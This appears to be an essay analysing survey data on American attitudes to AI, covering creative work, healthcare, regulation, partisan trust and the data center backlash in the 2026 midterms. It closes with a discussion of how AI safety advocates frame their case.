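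Americans reacted most mildly to AI-made songs. If they learned that AI had created a song they really liked, 58% wouldn't change their view of it and 38% would like it less, compared with 49% for a painting. Yam, who spent much of her childhood learning an instrument, had thought of music as a human skill and seemed surprised that so many people didn't mind AI-made music.

Americans reacted most harshly to AI-written speeches, with 71% saying they would think less of a local candidate who had used AI to write a speech they liked. This may be because voters listen to a speech partly to judge the person giving it, which they can't do if AI wrote the words, while they can still enjoy a song whoever wrote it. Reactions to news articles fell in between, with 56% saying they would feel less confident about what they had learned.

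Young adults minded AI art the most. Among those under 30, 53% said they would like a song less if they learned AI had made it, compared with 26% of people 65 and older. For a painting, the figures were 66% and 36%. Respondents were predicting their reactions to imagined situations, and someone who already liked a real song might mind less.

### No help, or no final say?

Wiblin wasn't sure how to interpret the 60% who wanted AI to play no role in decisions about governing the country. They might object to officials using AI even for assistance, or only to AI making the final decision, an objection he found much easier to understand.

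Pew's wording can be read both ways. "No role at all" seems to rule out AI help, but the item is about "making decisions", so people may have pictured AI in charge. Pew used milder verbs, such as "searching" and "developing", for the areas where people accepted AI, so part of the difference in their answers could come from how it described the tasks.

In the same survey, 54% said AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them, and 13% said it would. The share who ruled it out had fallen from 63% in 2024, but most of the people who changed their answer became unsure rather than trusting.

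When Wiblin asked whether the public was happier with AI assisting doctors than replacing them, Yam said she had been describing the conversation among professionals, and that the question was hard to ask the public. A year later, her team asked a version of it in a June 2026 survey of 3,488 adults (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*). For each of eight tasks, people could accept AI with a human doing the final review, accept it entirely on its own, or want it to have no part.

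For translation, 52% accepted AI with human review, 26% accepted it on its own and 12% wanted no AI. About half or more were open to AI analyzing or explaining scans and lab tests if a human reviewed the result. Wiblin's more sympathetic reading therefore fits much of medicine, where many people will accept AI's help as long as a person makes the final decision. A Gallup poll also supports this reading. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that providers underestimate how willing patients are to let AI make decisions about their treatment, but that this willingness depends on a human overseeing the AI.

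It doesn't fit insurance claims, where 46% wanted AI to have no part in the decision even though human review was one of the options, and only 5% would let AI decide alone. Some people do mean "no help" when they say "no role". These answers are only partial evidence about Wiblin's question, because nobody has offered the same three options for governing the country or choosing a jury. People may also trust a doctor to overrule a machine more than they trust a politician to.

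Human review doesn't remove other worries about AI in medicine. In the 2026 survey, Yam and colleagues report, 47% expected AI to make relationships between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to make them better. Views on relationships in general had been similar a year earlier, when 50% expected AI to make them worse and 5% better. People split about evenly on patients' health, with 37% expecting AI to lead to better results and 36% worse. Young adults were again more pessimistic: 45% of those under 30 expected worse results, up from 29% in 2022, while 42% of those 65 and older expected better ones.

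## Whether a backlash followed, and what it means for AI safety and policy

Wiblin thought the plans of AI companies could conflict with what the public wants. He said many people at those companies expect that within five years AI will improve itself, replace most people who work at a computer, and give such good advice that people let it make their decisions. He said this would "push so many buttons for the public", and that people who felt they were losing control might want to stop it, though they might also get used to it.

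Yam declined to predict a techlash and said AI might turn out to be a "nothing burger". She thought good news, such as AI improving diagnoses, could win over some of the many people who were still undecided. She and Wiblin agreed that a single event could move opinion quickly in either direction. Almost any outcome would fit that view, so Wiblin's expectation is easier to test.

### The internet and nuclear power

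Wiblin asked whether people always worry about new technology. Yam had looked up a Pew poll from 1999, when about 40% of Americans used the internet, and found that 62% liked having access to so much information. Some people complained about slow connections or worried about privacy, but she saw nothing like today's anxiety about AI.

The 1999 question is a poor comparison because it asked whether people liked something the internet gave them, not whether the internet worried them. AI also gets favorable answers when people are asked about its benefits. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 28% of US adults said chatbots help keep them informed, while 5% said chatbots make them less informed. Only 49% of adults used chatbots, so the 28% is about 57% of users. Yam called the comparison "apples and oranges", pointing out that people chose to go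 online but often encounter AI without knowing it.

Wiblin said that Americans felt good about nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, and that opinion turned around the time of Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania plant where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Polls broadly support this. Eugene Rosa and Riley Dunlap reviewed three decades of polls in 1994 and found that majority opinion had gone from supporting new plants in the 1970s to opposing them in the 1980s. But opponents had organized before the accident. In 1976, they got measures to restrict nuclear plants onto the ballot in seven states, and lost in all of them.

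Wiblin's other example was genetic engineering, which he said had made the public nervous from the start and still did after it became common. So far, public opinion about AI looks more like opinion about genetic engineering than about nuclear power, because people became worried early and without a disaster.

### Concern since 2021

*Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) gives the answers to Pew's main question for every year since it began.

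| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Mainly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |

Yam correctly told Wiblin that the concerned share had risen from 37% in 2021 to 50%, but the whole rise had happened by 2023, and the share has hardly moved since. A likely explanation is that ChatGPT became widely known between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, though Pew's question doesn't show why people changed their minds. The 2-point rise from 2025 to June 2026 could be due to chance, because the 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

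Concern rose among young adults even though the total held steady. In June 2026, 55% of people under 30 were more concerned than excited, 24 points more than in 2021, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). A year earlier, the figure was 47%. People 65 and older were still the most concerned, at 59%. The share of young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of US jobs also rose, from 61% in 2024 to 73%, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*.

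Americans were also more negative than positive about AI's longer-term effects. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expected a positive one. In 2024, when Pew asked about the United States rather than society, the figures were 35% and 17%. Young adults were the most pessimistic age group on this question, with 48% expecting a negative effect.

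In 2026, 31% expected AI to have a negative effect on their own lives and 23% a positive one. In 2024, 43% had expected AI to harm them personally. The lower figure in 2026 doesn't mean people have become less worried, because the older question had no option for a mix of good and bad, which 27% chose in 2026.

Most people also thought AI was moving too fast. Pew found that 63% said so in February and only 2% thought it was moving too slowly. An AP-NORC poll reported in October put the share who thought it was too fast at 64%, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

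### Does using AI make people worry?

Wiblin suspected that using AI might make people more worried about it, but comparing age groups can't settle this. People under 30 use AI more than their grandparents do, but they also have whole careers ahead of them, which could make them worry about AI even if they never used it.

The national figures show little sign that using chatbots has made many people mainly concerned about AI. That share rose by 1 point from 2024 to 2026, while the share of adults using chatbots rose from 33% to 49%. If chatbot use had made one in four of the new users mainly concerned, and nothing else had changed, the concerned share would have risen by about 4 points. Chatbot use may still have had a smaller effect, or a larger one that other people's growing comfort with AI offset.

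People also judge their own use of AI more favorably than its effect on others. In 2026, 21% of adults said chatbots help their creativity and 11% said chatbots hurt it. A year earlier, 53% had expected AI to make people in general worse at thinking creatively. So someone can find a chatbot useful and still worry about what it will do to other people.

Following the same people over time, as Wiblin proposed, would be a better test. Pew could compare how opinions changed among panel members who started using AI and those who didn't. It would still need to ask why people started, because someone whose employer replaced half the office with AI might both take up chatbots and become anxious as a result.

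### Regulation and trust

In 2024, 58% of the public were more worried that the government wouldn't go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% that it would go too far. But 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Yam said experts felt much the same.

By February 2026, the share lacking confidence in the government had risen to 67%, while the figure for companies was still 59%. Americans still wanted more regulation. In a University of Pennsylvania survey, nearly two-thirds of people, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI ‘too little,’ survey shows*).

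The steady figure for companies and the small rise for the government conceal much larger changes within each party.

| Little or no confidence in... | Year | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government to regulate AI | 2024 | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 61% | 74% |
| Companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 53% | 65% |

Yam told Wiblin that AI was, for now, "a bit above the fray" of party politics, and that the one partisan difference was Republicans' greater distrust of the government. Wiblin called the lack of division hopeful, and the show notes described AI as something that unites Americans. But the figures Yam quoted came from August 2024, when Joe Biden was president. In another Pew survey from March 2025, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust in the US to regulate AI, according to The Next Web (2026). The question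 was worded differently, but the parties seem to have already swapped places six months before the interview. People were probably judging the president as well as the government's ability to regulate AI.

The parties also differ on how important it is for the US to lead in developing AI. In June 2026, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew Research Center that it was extremely or very important. Yam was right about the demand for AI regulation, which has support in both parties, but Republicans and Democrats now differ in how much they trust the people who would regulate or build it.

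### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. In the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*) wrote that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures. Chow (2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*) saw a larger role for AI, writing that opposition to data centers helped shape key races.

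Polls can support either view, depending on their questions. The table combines figures from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| Poll | What people were asked | Share giving AI or data centers as the answer |
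|---|---|---|
| New York Times/Siena | Most important issue for their vote, in their own words | Under 0.5% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Most important problem facing the US | 3% |
| NBC News, October | Most important issue facing the country | 3% |
| Post-election poll cited by the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan | What drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centers were in their vote | 56% (crucial or major) |

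In the exit poll, which named AI and data centers, people could call them a major factor without ranking them above all other issues. A voter could name the cost of living as the top issue and still be angry about a data center, especially since the main complaint about data centers is that they raise electricity bills. People choosing a top issue were also weighing AI against long-established issues. In the Times/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy, though under 1% chose it.

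Campaigns clearly thought the subject could win votes. Democrats aired ads against technology companies or data centers in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Reason* noted that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggested that the ads no longer set anyone apart because candidates in both parties had turned against data centers. Democrats may also have used these ads more often in difficult races.

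Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records favorable to AI. That is weak evidence that their records hurt them, because the article doesn't say how many of the Republicans who kept their seats had similar records.

The local ballot measures are better evidence, because people voted on data centers directly. The side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters passed 27 measures that restricted or objected to data centers and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement. Places that hold such votes probably have more organized opposition than most. But national exit polls also found that large majorities of voters, including most Republicans, opposed having a data center in their community, according to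 CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

Republican politicians differed from their voters on data centers. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (most skeptical of AI) to 5 (most favorable). The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

There was a backlash, but it was narrower than the one Wiblin had in mind. Its main target was data centers, which neither he nor Yam brought up in the interview, and it grew while more people were starting to use chatbots. Many objections were about bills, water and the local environment, but Buchanan also heard people in focus groups call data centers "soulless" and wonder whether they would be used for surveillance. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, thought voters were angry less about any one thing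 AI had done than about a world that felt "less and less in their control". Yam and Wiblin had both described something similar.

### What follows for safety and policy

Yam pointed out that people want regulation but distrust the regulators. They may still support a new law, since some people may lack confidence in the government because they expect it to do too little. Rules will probably be easier to defend if outsiders can check whether companies and officials follow them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, pointed to testing before release and incident reporting. He said existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but not with existential risk. Nick Penniman, who founded the political reform group Issue One, wanted a dedicated federal agency to evaluate AI systems before release. Such an agency would have to win over the many people who doubt that the government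 can do the job.

Wiblin's main point was that the public isn't chiefly worried about the catastrophes that concern many people in AI safety. Pew's open-ended answers support him, since people wrote more about losing human abilities than about losing control of AI. A backlash could therefore restrict uses that safety advocates don't object to. Wiblin was nervous that regulation might go too far in education and healthcare, where he is keen to see AI used.

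Data center bans are another case where acting on public anger would only partly serve safety. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026) cites the journalist Casey Newton's point that AI companies can build in other states or countries. But bans could slow AI down. Hashim reported a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in US data center capacity.

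Yam said lawmakers consider how much a subject is "bubbling up" among their constituents. This suggests that public opinion has little effect on policy unless people think about the subject without being asked about it in a survey. Even then, Congress may not act. Newton noted that years of anger at social media companies after 2016 never led to meaningful regulation from Congress.

Hashim expected AI to be different. He predicted that a strong law requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models would pass in the first months of 2027. His reasons had more to do with Congress than with voters. Democrats had large majorities, had made AI a priority and had less need to compromise, though President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, also saw the period right after the midterms as the best time to pass legislation, before the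 next primaries make it harder.

An issue can matter in politics even if most people don't consider it a top issue. Brad Carson, who leads a network of political groups that support AI safety, said politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Hashim and colleagues compared these voters to people who vote mainly on guns or abortion.

Safety advocates disagree about whether to appeal to these everyday worries or talk mainly about catastrophe. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2025 essay that people who fear extinction from AI should say so plainly rather than lead with milder concerns. In at least one campaign ad, in Montana, the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned that AI might cause human extinction.

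The case for starting with everyday worries is that far more people already have them. Merchant, a critic of the technology industry, described voters as angry and united after the data center votes, and wanted this to be just the beginning. Penniman understood why people might start with children's safety, but thought AI was developing too quickly to regulate one issue at a time.

In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with 10,800 people, some of whom read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI. The headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms, which still worried them more. This weakens the objection that warnings about extinction distract from present problems. But the experiments measured concern shortly after people read a headline, so they don't show which message would win votes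 or get a law passed.

Groups spending on elections have already partly combined the two approaches. According to Gage, AI safety groups and populist groups opposed to the industry together spent $44.4 million on the midterms, compared with $27.9 million by groups on the industry's side. The safety and populist groups may find it harder to agree on a law. Testing the most powerful models would do nothing about electricity bills, and many of the young union members Mamo met in Michigan were worried about their own careers. He admitted that policymakers don't yet have a good answer for them.
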